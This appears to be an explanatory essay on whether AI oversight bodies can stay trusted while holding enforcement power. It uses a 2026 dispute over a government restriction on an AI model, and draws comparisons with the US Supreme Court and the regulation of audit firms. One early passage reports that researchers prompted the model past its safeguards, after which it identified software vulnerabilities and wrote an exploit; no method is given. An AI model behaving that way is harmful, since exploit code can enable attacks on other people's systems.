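# Can AI oversight bodies stay trusted while holding real enforcement power?

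## What it means to trust an oversight body, and what enforcement power adds

An AI oversight body is an organisation that checks AI developers or their systems on behalf of other people. Some are government offices that test models before release. Others are private auditors whom developers hire, and American lawmakers have begun to draft schemes for licensing these auditors. A verifier is an oversight body whose main task is to establish whether a developer's claims are true or its safeguards work. Oversight bodies differ widely in enforcement power, meaning the ability to penalise developers or stop their activities. Many can only report what they find, while the European Union can fine the makers of large models and order a model off the market.

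An oversight body that everyone is free to ignore can be right and still change nothing. If it can halt a product, the companies it inspects and the politicians above it have a strong interest in what it concludes. They may lobby it, cut its budget, replace its head or hide things from it. Other industries have long faced the question of whether a body can hold such power and still have people believe its findings, but the question is fairly new in AI.

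Both situations arose in Washington within about a week of June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main office for testing AI models, and it works with developers that volunteer them. Administration officials told it to stop publishing its reviews, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Gizmodo, in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarised. The testing carried on, and the results went into a drawer. (Not all of them: NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, lists later assessments of two Chinese models.)

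On 9 June the developer Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it past its safeguards, and it pointed out software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving access to any foreign national, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the order as the first time the US government had ordered a company to restrict one of its AI models. The controls lasted until 30 June.

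Outsiders could not settle whether the finding was serious, because the government's letter gave no specifics and its evidence was only verbal, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic, which had a product to defend, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including some of its rivals', found the same vulnerabilities and could produce the same exploit. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic itself had judged the version without safeguards too risky for general release, so an easy way around the safeguards would matter. CAISI, the office with the expertise, seems to have tested the model shortly before the order, but it had no power. Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among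 people with influence over the president.

### What trust in an institution consists of

"Trust" covers several things here, and they can come apart.

Legitimacy is the belief that a body has the right to decide, held even by people who dislike a given decision. The political scientist David Easton, writing in the 1960s and 1970s, distinguished two kinds of support. Specific support is approval of a body because one likes its recent decisions. Diffuse support is loyalty and goodwill that last even when one dislikes its decisions. Observers can tell the two apart only when the body disappoints people. The popularity of a powerless evaluator is therefore hard to interpret, because the evaluator has never taken anything away from anyone and nobody knows how much goodwill would remain if it did.

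Credibility is the expectation that a body's findings are accurate and that it will carry out its threats. A body can have one without the other. CAISI has a reputation for technical talent but can't threaten enforcement. The Commerce Department showed in June that it would act, but left people unsure whether its findings were accurate.

Procedural fairness means being heard, treated neutrally and given reasons, whatever the outcome. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with police and courts for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He found that their view of the authorities' legitimacy depended heavily on whether they thought the procedure was fair, and much less on whether they had won. Applying this finding to a company with billions at stake and a legal department is a stretch, but Anthropic's complaint in June was largely about procedure. The company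 accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but objected that this order had not come through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Even a candid annual report does not meet this definition if it isn't addressed to a particular forum.

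Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who studied the European Union, named two sources of legitimacy: participation (citizens had a say) and results (the decisions solve their problems). Vivien Schmidt later added the quality of the process in between, including how open and accountable it is. An AI evaluator has to rely on process because it is weak on the other two. Few citizens have any say in how it tests a model, and its best result is a disaster that does not happen, which nobody can see. Yet Schmidt held that although a bad process discredits an institution, a good one does not make up for missing participation or poor results.

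### A ladder of powers

The powers of oversight bodies form a rough ladder, from the mildest to the most drastic:

1. Observe: the body sees models, documents or staff, and reports privately.
2. Publish: it tells everyone what it found.
3. Refer: it hands its findings to an enforcer, such as a prosecutor or a ministry, which decides what to do.
4. Certify: it grants or withholds a certificate that customers, insurers or the law ask for.
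5. Fine: it makes the developer pay.
6. Stop: it keeps a product off the market or takes it off.

This order of powers is only approximate. Where the law forbids sale without a certificate, withholding one stops the sale. Publishing damning findings can cost a company more than a modest fine. Separate organisations can also hold different powers. In June, the directive to stop publishing moved CAISI closer to only observing, while the department above it used the strongest power.

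### Four audiences

One group can trust an oversight body while another distrusts it. For AI, the four groups whose trust matters most are the public, developers, elected politicians and other governments.

Developers decide how much to show an inspector beyond what is required. In June Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed it. When the controls ended, the company promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work beside official evaluators and computing power for their tests. These promises are weak evidence that coercion produces cooperation, because they were voluntary and a company whose newest product has just been switched off for eighteen days has good reason to promise a lot.

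Politicians control an oversight body's budget and leadership, and often whether it exists. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's newly chosen head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer linked the removal in part to hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The Republican senator Ted Budd, however, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. In his letter, which his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he praised the centre for exposing security flaws in Chinese models. This is mostly what Easton calls specific support, and it leaves open how Budd would react to an equally harsh finding about an American company.

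Other governments have to decide whether to accept the body's findings or repeat the work themselves. They have little reason to regard a finding as neutral when the order based on it singles out foreign nationals.

### How power lowers trust, and how it raises it

The simplest danger is capture, in which a body comes to serve the industry or politicians it should be independent of. Enforcement power raises this risk because when a finding can halt a product worth billions, it is rational to spend millions influencing the people who write it. Even if the body resists, outsiders know the stakes and have grounds for suspicion. Those who lose from a halt also know it, while the people it may have protected usually never find out.

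Mistakes also do more harm when an oversight body can enforce its findings. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous (the numbers are invented). It catches 8 of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 harmless ones, so 9 of its 17 alarms are false. If the evaluator only publishes its findings, each false alarm leads to a dispute with a developer. If it can stop products, nine companies lose weeks of sales for no reason. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but the body's reputation suffers more in the second. A body that can stop a model also takes more of the blame for the two dangerous ones it missed.

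Candour is the subtler problem. A developer that discovers a flaw in its own model can own up or keep quiet. In money terms, owning up pays only if

D < p × C

where D is the cost of disclosing the flaw, p is the chance that the body would have found it anyway, and C is the cost of getting caught hiding it. If disclosure leads to a halt that costs $10 million, and the body detects one hidden flaw in ten, then the penalty for concealment has to exceed $100 million before honesty is the cheaper course. Real companies also have consciences, leaky staff and reputations. But the inequality shows what goes wrong when lawmakers add a power to punish and leave the power to inspect as it was: D rises, p stays put, and silence becomes more attractive.

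Enforcement power can help because a right to compel access to models, records and staff raises p in the same inequality. It also gives outsiders more reason to trust a report of "no serious problems found", since a tester who relies on voluntary access sees only what the developer chooses to show.

People may also trust a body more because they have seen it act. Hilary Sutcliffe, who directs a project on trust in technology governance, made this case in the Carnegie Council's *If “trust is a must,” three practical things that AI regulators need* (2022). Drawing on her project's research, she argued that citizens trust governance most when regulators visibly penalise organisations and publish breaches, and that they lose trust when regulators seem more interested in removing obstacles to technology. She also cited a British finding that 82% of people felt more protected when they had heard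 of the regulator. This evidence concerns what people say about regulators in general, and does not show that trust in a particular regulator rises after it gains a particular power.

### Institutionalised distrust

One old answer to worries about powerful bodies is to build suspicion of them into their design. Elections, divided powers and independent courts all assume that officials may abuse their positions, and because of those checks, citizens can more safely trust officials. The Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka called this the paradox of democracy. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite gave the example of the jury, which has twelve people decide instead of one because any one of them might be corrupt.

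Institutionalised distrust means that people trust an AI oversight body because others can check it. The body gives written reasons, its leaders' terms expire, and a panel takes the big decisions. Developers can appeal, and another organisation has the skill to repeat the tests. The June order looks poor by this standard. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026) reports that dozens of cybersecurity leaders signed a letter against it, and that export-control experts argued the government lacked the legal authority to impose it. Yet the pressure to reopen access that Transformer described came from the Treasury secretary and the president's chief of staff, so a developer without allies at that level would have had a harder time.

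The checks have drawbacks. Rotating auditors keeps them from growing too close to a client, but it also loses their knowledge of the client's systems. A second organisation able to repeat the tests needs the same scarce experts as the first. Appeals take time, which is a problem if the model is dangerous. Although the checks make a body worthy of trust, people may not notice.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

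*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted on 17–23 February 2026. In the survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively", up from 62% in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% in both years.

Between the two surveys, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Over the same period, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. People may have been reacting to the change in AI policy or to the change of president. Either way, this is specific support, and an oversight body close to the White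 House should expect similar swings in public confidence.

People can have low confidence in a regulator and still want it to have strong powers. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 US adults on 18–19 June, during the Fable halt, and found that 81% supported letting the federal government block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". If that figure and Pew's 67% held in a single sample, at least 48% of adults would want the government to have this power while doubting its ability to regulate well. The wording may explain some of this, since it doesn't specify who decides whether a system poses a risk, which was what the June dispute was about. When Verasight asked "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?", 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

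British opinion on enforcement power looks similar. In a survey of more than 3,500 UK residents, 88% thought it important that government or regulators can stop an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's article *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*.

*Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that a median of 53% of adults across 25 countries trust the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. These figures measure public opinion, so they are only a rough guide to what other governments think. In the same research, 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI and 47% did not. The 2025 question was about trust and the 2026 survey's was about confidence, so the twenty-point difference between them should not be read as a drop over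 one year.

In two 2025 surveys, Americans preferred independent experts to government or AI companies for overseeing AI. Anthropic (2026) had YouGov ask 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, in November and December 2025, whom they trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Independent experts got 43%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and AI companies 15%. Anthropic is itself an AI company, but the result doesn't obviously favor it, since AI companies came last. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a nationally representative Gallup survey from 2025 with the same ranking: 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests, 48% the government and 37% each company. Neither question named the experts or said who would pay them or what they could do to a developer that failed. Respondents were therefore judging experts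 who had not yet used enforcement power against them, for example by taking away a popular product.

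## The US Supreme Court: authority without the means to compel

The US Supreme Court can strike down an act of Congress or rule that the president has acted illegally, but it commands no army, and Congress sets its budget. When it rules against the government, it relies on the officials it has overruled to comply. Alexander Hamilton found this reassuring. Urging New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution in 1788, he wrote in the 78th *Federalist* paper that the judiciary has "neither Force nor Will but merely judgment" and needs the executive's help even to carry out its judgments.

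The other branches of government don't always obey the Court, so their obedience needs explaining when it does occur. In 1983 the Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not let one of its chambers veto the decisions of government agencies. According to Vanberg's *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany*, Congress had passed more than 200 new laws containing similar vetoes by the end of 1992.

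Staton and Moore (2011), in *Judicial Power in Domestic and International Politics*, call a court powerful only if it is both autonomous (its judges decide as they think the law requires) and effective (governments comply even with rulings they dislike). A perfect record of compliance does little by itself to show that a court is powerful, because the judges may only be ordering what the government was going to do anyway. Similarly, an AI evaluator whose recommendations developers always accept may only be recommending what they already planned to do.

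### Marbury v. Madison

In March 1801, in the last days of his presidency, John Adams appointed William Marbury as a justice of the peace. Adams signed the commission and his secretary of state sealed it, but nobody delivered it before Thomas Jefferson took office, and the new administration withheld it. Marbury asked the Supreme Court to order James Madison, Jefferson's secretary of state, to deliver it.

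This put Chief Justice John Marshall in a bad position. (He had also been the secretary of state who failed to deliver the commission, and a judge with that conflict of interest would be expected to recuse himself today.) Madison would probably ignore an order to deliver it, but if Marshall held that courts could not give orders to the executive, he would give up that power for good.

Marshall's decision of 1803 avoided both. He held that Marbury had a right to his commission and that Madison was breaking the law by withholding it. But he also held that Congress had violated the Constitution by allowing people to bring such requests directly to the Supreme Court, so the Court could not issue the order. Jefferson's side won the case and so had no order to defy. In the same ruling, the Court struck down part of a federal law and set a precedent for doing so again.

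Vanberg notes that many people of the founding era expected judges to have this power, and American courts were already reviewing state laws when Marshall claimed it. The justices were slow to use it. Within a week of *Marbury* they declined to challenge Jefferson's party over its repeal of a law that created new federal judgeships, and they did not strike down another major federal law until 1857.

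### Why governments obey

President Andrew Jackson supposedly responded to an 1832 ruling in favour of the Cherokee by saying, "John Marshall has made his decision, now let him enforce it". Vanberg (2004), in *Implementation, Public Support, and Transparency*, calls the quotation apocryphal, but it illustrates the Court's problem well, which is that it cannot enforce its own rulings. The political scientists Vanberg and Clifford Carrubba have each tried to explain why governments so often comply anyway.

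A stripped-down version of the argument goes like this. A court rules against a government, which can either comply or evade the ruling. Evasion lets the government keep a policy it wants, and g is what that is worth to it. The public may or may not notice, and n is the chance that it does. If it notices, voters who think governments should obey courts will punish this one, and v is what the punishment costs. The government obeys if

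n × v > g

A developer deciding whether to admit a flaw makes a similar calculation, except that the punishment would come from a regulator. The numbers in the examples below are invented, and v and g are in percentage points of the vote at the next election.

| Situation | n | v | n × v | g | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure ruling, respected court | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 3 | defies |
| Clear, public ruling, respected court | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 3 | obeys |
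| Clear, public ruling, less respected court | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | defies |

Voters are more likely to notice evasion when journalists can explain the ruling in a sentence. That is enough to change the government's decision in the second row, but not in the third, where voters care less about the court even though they see the evasion just as clearly.

*Chadha* seems to fit the first row, since few voters could say what a legislative veto is. A German ruling failed for a different reason. In 1995 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a Bavarian rule that required a crucifix in every public elementary classroom. The public noticed, but its anger was at the court. More than 30,000 protesters gathered in Munich, and over 700,000 people signed a petition. Bavarian politicians stood to lose votes by complying, so v was zero or even negative. The state parliament passed a new law that still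 put a cross in every classroom and told principals to look for a compromise if parents objected.

In *The Value of Vagueness*, Staton and Vanberg (2008) start from the established finding that governments are less likely to implement vague judicial opinions than clear ones. They argue that judges still write vague opinions partly because judges are unsure which policy would work, and partly because vagueness hides government defiance that judges expect and can't prevent.

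Judges can also avoid a confrontation. Schroeder (2017) describes their choice as either making concessions the government will tolerate or conceding nothing and risking defiance. According to *Pushing boundaries*, a paper on how courts handle lawmakers who may not comply, Vanberg's work suggests that the German court holds back when the public is unlikely to notice evasion.

In Staton and Moore's account of Carrubba's work, judges build up their power over time through prudence, and the public supports them if it comes to see them as acting on its behalf. In the inequality, this means v can grow. With n at 0.5 and v at 2, a court can safely make demands that leave the government less than 1 point worse off. If v reaches 10, the limit rises to 5. *Marbury* was an extreme case of prudence because the government had nothing to gain by defying the ruling.

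Some experimental evidence suggests that v depends on the kind of court. Amanda Driscoll, Jay Krehbiel and Michael Nelson, the guests in the Niskanen Center's *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?*, ran survey experiments in the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland for their book on judicial review. They found that a ruling from an independent court can lead citizens to punish an executive who oversteps the constitution, while a ruling from a weak court has no such effect. The real effect may be smaller than the surveys suggest, because it is easier to say one would punish a government than to vote against one's own party.

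### Where public loyalty comes from

Political scientists disagree about why voters would defend a court. Gregory Caldeira and James Gibson argued in the 1990s that the Supreme Court has a reservoir of diffuse support, a loyalty that rests more on democratic values, such as belief in the rule of law, than on agreement with its decisions. On this theory, people learn this loyalty early in life, and judicial symbols such as the robes reinforce it whenever they pay attention to a case. An unpopular ruling may lower support for a while, but support recovers because the values remain.

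Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston argued in 2013 that people grant the Court legitimacy largely according to how close it seems to their own ideology. Gibson and Nelson replied in 2015 that ideology matters much less than they had claimed.

The dispute bears on whether governments comply. If Caldeira and Gibson are right, a government that defies an unpopular ruling will lose votes even among people who dislike the ruling. If Bartels and Johnston are right, mostly the people who liked the ruling will mind, so the Court could restrain a government when the public already agreed with the judges but would be of little help to an unpopular minority.

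### The Dobbs ruling

On 24 June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had established a constitutional right to abortion. The ruling gave researchers an unusually hard test of these theories.

The Court had moved away from public opinion before then. *A decade-long longitudinal survey* (Stephen Jessee, Neil Malhotra and Maya Sen, 2022) asked between 1,500 and 2,258 Americans in each of 2010, 2020 and 2021 how they would settle the policy questions in that year's most prominent cases, 32 cases in all. Because the justices were voting on the same questions, the researchers could place both groups on one ideological scale. In 2010 and 2020 the Court stood almost exactly where the average American did. In 2021, after the conservative Amy Coney Barrett had replaced the liberal Ruth Bader Ginsburg, it stood near the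 average Republican and to the right of roughly three-quarters of Americans. Many people, especially Democrats, still expected more liberal rulings than they got. Some of the anger in 2022 may therefore have come from people noticing a change that was already a year old.

The gap has fluctuated since 2020. Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2026), in *Is the Supreme Court veering rightward?*, extended the series to six surveys, one each April from 2020 to 2025, with 2,000 to 2,218 respondents per survey. The Court was clearly to the right of the public in 2021, 2022 and 2024. It was also to the right in the other three years, but the difference was not statistically significant. New appointments can't explain these swings, because the median justice stayed the same from 2021. The justices may have moderated after the backlash to *Dobbs*, or they may have chosen cases in which the public shared their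 conservative view, such as the 2023 case on race in university admissions. Either would be the kind of prudence Carrubba describes, but the data do not show the justices' motives, and litigants also influence which cases reach the Court.

Matthew Levendusky and colleagues studied loss of loyalty to the Court, as distinct from its distance from the public, in *Has the Supreme Court become just another political branch?* (2024). They combined 18 national surveys from two decades with eight waves of a panel, which can show individuals changing their minds because it interviews the same people repeatedly. They found little partisan polarisation in earlier years, but in 2022 and 2023 Democrats and Republicans clearly differed in how favourably they saw the Court, how much they trusted it, how legitimate they thought it was and whether they wanted to reform it. Levendusky told the Annenberg Public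 Policy Center, in *Politicians in robes*, that there was "no real evidence of political polarization" in views of the Court before *Dobbs*.

That claim is a bit too strong for approval ratings, because Gallup found that the gap between the parties averaged 18 points from 2000 to 2010 and has averaged 32 points since. But approval is supposed to follow the Court's decisions. The split over legitimacy was new in 2022, and it supports Bartels and Johnston's view.

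Gibson, who had helped to build the reservoir theory, also found a loss of support. *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?* (Gibson, 2024) compared five surveys that measured diffuse support with the same three questions. The share of people who gave no supportive answers was just over 31% in July and December 2020, about 26% in March 2021, and 45% in July 2022, weeks after *Dobbs*. It was 41% in February 2023, and the change in Gibson's overall index of support since July 2022 was not statistically significant. Each survey interviewed different people, so the figures can't show who changed their mind, and events other than *Dobbs* may also have contributed to the loss between March 2021 and July 2022.

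The analysis of the 2023 survey, which covers 919 people, also shows signs of recovery. In 2022, the more people knew about *Dobbs*, the more closely their view of it tracked their loyalty to the Court. The coefficient for this effect of awareness fell from 0.43 in 2022 to 0.15 in 2023, when belief in the rule of law was the best predictor of loyalty. When Gibson added three democratic values to his analysis, the share of variation in loyalty that he could explain rose from 26% to 44%. He takes this as a possible sign that these values were restoring loyalty to the Court. But nobody measured them in the weeks after the ruling, so it is impossible to tell whether their link with loyalty had ever weakened.

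Gibson's results seem to conflict with the panel study on the effect of party. Republicans were somewhat more loyal to the Court than others in 2023, but party made no significant difference once he accounted for other attitudes, including views of *Dobbs* and how close people felt to the Court ideologically. Party probably affects loyalty mainly through these two attitudes, so the studies may disagree less than they seem to.

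Together, the studies support a modest version of the reservoir theory. The Court had a good deal of public loyalty before *Dobbs*, and most people kept at least some of it afterward. But that one ruling visibly damaged this loyalty, and the damage lasted at least until the following winter.

### Polling in 2026

Four years after *Dobbs*, the Court was losing approval among Republicans as well. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 33% of Americans approved of the job it was doing, the lowest figure since Gallup first asked the question in 2000, when 62% approved. Republican approval had fallen to 58% from 79% the previous September, while 35% of independents and 12% of Democrats approved. Gallup suggested that Republicans were reacting to rulings against the Trump administration on tariffs and birthright citizenship. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Supreme Court faces sour American public,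 poll finds* that overall approval was 34% in September.

Marquette Law School's polls show higher approval of the Court than Gallup's. *Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines* (Conway, 2026) reports 47% approval in July and 43% in September. Marquette's results have no undecided respondents, but excluding them from Gallup's July results would raise Gallup's approval figure only to 35%, so most of the gap must have another cause, perhaps the way each pollster reaches people. Both pollsters found a decline among Republicans, whose approval in Marquette's polls fell from 84% in February 2025 to 74% in July 2026.

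Both theories allow approval to fall when the Court rules against one's own side. Trust in the judicial branch comes closer to measuring diffuse support, and it has not recovered either. Gallup measured it at 49% in September 2025, near the record low of 47% from 2022. A year later, trust and approval were both at or near their lows, as Jones (2026) reported in *U.S. Supreme Court Begins Term With Historically Low Ratings*. If diffuse support is recovering, either it is doing so slowly or newer rulings are eroding it just as fast.

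Popular decisions do not seem to improve the Court's public standing much. Somin (2026), in *New Survey Data on Public Perceptions of the Supreme Court*, noted that most of the major recent decisions had majority support in a Marquette poll, yet people's views of the Court were modestly negative. People may remember the rulings that angered them. An AI oversight body that rules against each political camp in turn should expect a similar public response, even if all its rulings are correct.

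### What an AI body could copy

Giving clear public reasons is the Court practice that an AI body could most easily adopt. The inequality works only if outsiders can tell what a body has ordered and whether anyone is complying. The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 did badly on this because the letter gave no specifics. But fully explaining a dangerous flaw may teach people to exploit it, a difficulty judges rarely face. An AI body could instead publish its standard and conclusion, and show the technical evidence to a second body that can keep it confidential.

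Consistency matters for a related reason. Anthropic said that weaker models, including some of its rivals', could produce the same exploit. A body that halts one company's model has to be able to explain why it left the others alone, or people will assume the decision was political. But the research on the Supreme Court doesn't isolate the effect of consistency, so the case for it rests more on general findings about fair procedure.

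An AI oversight body would find the Supreme Court's restraint harder to copy. It could start with demands that developers can easily meet, such as fixing a documented flaw before release, and leave its largest powers unused until it has a track record. But it can't choose when a dangerous model arrives, whereas the Court chooses most of its cases and can wait for a convenient one. Marshall's caution denied Marbury a minor post, while the same caution about a dangerous model might do far more harm.

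A new body cannot copy the Court's reservoir of public support. Nobody grows up learning to respect an AI evaluator, and at first few people will know that it exists. This matters less in its dealings with companies, because a developer that refuses to pay a lawful fine will face a court and, eventually, the police. It matters much more with politicians, who consider how voters will react before interfering with the body, as they would before defying a court. When officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing and removed its new head, they had little reason to fear voters. The law may offer some protection, but how much depends partly on the Supreme Court, which ruled in 2026 on the dismissal of agency heads.

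A body that lacks authority of its own may be able to rely on another institution's. The European Court of Justice began as an international tribunal that governments seemed willing to ignore. Its judges held that European law gave individual citizens rights in certain circumstances and took precedence over national law, which allowed national courts to apply it. Governments found it much harder to ignore their own courts, according to the political scientist Karen Alter, whose work Staton and Moore review. An AI body could likewise ask ordinary courts to enforce its orders, or write standards that insurers and large customers adopt. Staton and Moore warn that national courts have no guaranteed power over their own governments either. Support from the courts would add little where a government already ignores its judges.

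## Company auditors and their regulator, from Arthur Andersen to the PCAOB

Any company that sells shares to the public in the United States must publish yearly accounts and have an outside accounting firm check them. Managers prepare the accounts, and the auditor tests a sample of the records behind them and signs an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion because they can't inspect the records themselves. This gives the auditor a good deal of power, since a company without a clean opinion will struggle to borrow money or stay on a stock exchange.

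Refusing to sign is awkward for an auditor, because the company chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who refuses may lose the client to a more relaxed rival, and the investors whom the refusal would protect don't do the hiring. Liu and Matsuno (2026) note in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* that clients may prefer auditors who finish efficiently and don't raise many concerns. Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest because bond issuers pay them, and so do the private auditors whom AI developers hire.

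### Reputation and Enron

The traditional answer was that reputation keeps auditors honest. The economist Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that a large audit firm has the most to lose from a scandal, because all its other clients may leave. On this theory, a firm will refuse to approve one client's false accounts as long as

F < p × R

where F is what that client is worth to the firm, p is the chance that the truth comes out, and R is the value of the business the firm would then lose. American judges found this persuasive. In 1990 Frank Easterbrook, upholding the dismissal of a fraud suit against an auditor, reasoned that two years of audit fees could not come close to what the firm would lose if people thought it covered up frauds.

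Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest audit firms, looked safe by this reasoning. In 2000 it earned $52 million from Enron, a Houston energy trading company, out of worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. If a scandal would cost Andersen all its revenue, approving false accounts to keep Enron as a client made financial sense only if the chance of discovery was below about 1 in 180.

Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts even though Enron had moved debts and losses into partnerships and reported profits on its dealings with them. Enron's own finance chief ran some of these partnerships. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits for several years, and in December it went bankrupt.

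Individual partners decide what to sign, though the theory treats the firm as one decision-maker. For David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, Enron was most of his practice, so his own R was barely larger than F. Consulting and other non-audit work made up $27 million of the $52 million, so a dispute over the accounts put more than the audit fee at risk. Andersen had people whose job was to resist, including Carl Bass, a member of its in-house group of accounting experts. Bass objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters.

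In October 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market, began questioning Enron. Andersen's Houston staff shredded Enron documents in bulk and stopped only after the SEC sent a subpoena in November. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice in March 2002, a jury convicted it in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. In 2005, when little of the firm remained, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

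It is unclear whether Andersen collapsed because people stopped trusting it, which would suggest that reputation does discipline auditors after all. Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich found in 2002 that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell in the days after it admitted the shredding, which suggested that investors had begun to doubt those accounts too. Other researchers later replied that unrelated bad news, particularly for energy companies, came out on the same days. The criminal charge also gave clients a good reason to leave even if they still trusted Andersen's work, because a convicted firm stood to lose its right to audit public companies.

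Andersen's collapse is better evidence that fear of losing a firm's reputation may not deter the individuals who can ruin it for everyone else there. The firm had already had a warning in June 2001, when it paid the SEC $7 million over its audits of the rubbish collector Waste Management.

Andersen's collapse also left only four large audit firms: Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers, known as the Big Four. In 2005, prosecutors settled a case against KPMG over illegal tax shelters for $456 million instead of taking the firm to trial, amid worry in Washington about going from four firms to three. A regulator's threat to shut down a firm is hard to believe if the market can't do without that firm. The same would be true of AI evaluators if only two or three were competent to test the largest models.

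### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously in July 2002. The act barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It required independent directors on the company's board to hire and pay the auditor, which managers had often done before, and it required the lead audit partner to hand over each client after five years. Companies still chose and paid their own auditors. A later experiment in India changed that arrangement for pollution auditors.

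The act also stopped the profession from supervising itself. Audit firms had reviewed one another every three years under a scheme the profession funded, according to Gipper, Leuz and Maffett's *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2019). Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 and passed it.

Congress replaced these reviews with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation whose five board members the SEC appoints. Listed companies provide most of its money through a compulsory fee, so the board does not rely on the firms it inspects or on Congress for annual funding. It still needs the SEC's approval for both its budget and the fee, as the PCAOB's *Strategic Plan and Annual Budget* confirms.

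A firm has to register with the PCAOB before it can audit a listed company. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. It picks some audits because they look risky and others at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. Inspectors read the working papers and interview the audit team. If they think the auditor signed off without enough evidence, the firm can respond. If the response doesn't satisfy them, they publish the problem as a "Part I finding", with the name of the audit firm but not of its client.

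Inspectors also look at how the whole firm controls the quality of its work. The board keeps its criticisms of these controls, known as "Part II" criticisms, secret if the firm deals with them within 12 months, and publishes them if it does not. Firms may hide faults from an inspector that can punish them, and this rule helps by giving them a reason to admit faults and fix them. For serious violations the board can fine firms and individuals, bar people from the profession and cancel a firm's registration.

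Because of the secrecy, investors don't know which accounts rest on a weak audit. They would probably use the information if they had it. *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, a working paper on the PCAOB's website, reports that share prices respond to inspection results only when investors can connect a result to a particular company.

### Whether inspections work

If investors believe a company's reported profits, a surprise in those profits should move its share price more. Gipper and colleagues used this idea to test whether inspections had made accounts more credible. They took the three days around each company's yearly earnings announcement and estimated

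response = abnormal change in share price ÷ earnings surprise

where "abnormal" means beyond the movement of the market as a whole, and the surprise is the gap between actual earnings and analysts' forecasts.

So much changed after Enron that a simple before-and-after comparison could not isolate the effect of the PCAOB's inspections. But the inspections reached companies at different times, depending on who audited them and when their financial year ended. Gipper and colleagues could therefore compare companies whose auditors had already been inspected with companies whose auditors had not. For the large audit firms, they compared 4,289 companies that had American auditors with 579 foreign companies that were also listed in the United States but had auditors abroad, whom the board was not yet inspecting.

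An earnings surprise of 1% moved the share price of a company in the first group by 3.7% before the inspections and by about 4.4% afterwards, an increase of almost a fifth. The effect was weak after the limited trial inspections of 2003 and clearer after the first full inspections in 2004.

Foreign companies differ from American ones in many ways, so the small audit firms offer a better test. The PCAOB took three years to inspect them all, so companies whose auditors had not yet been inspected could serve as the comparison. In this test, the response rose from 3.7% to 4.7%. But the sample had only 1,338 yearly observations, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers added controls for each company.

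They also tested two rival explanations. If companies had cleaned up their own accounts out of fear after Enron, Andersen's former clients should have shown the largest increase, but they did not. The other explanation was that the effect came from a different part of Sarbanes-Oxley, which made auditors give an opinion on many companies' internal controls. But the estimated effect was larger among companies without such an opinion.

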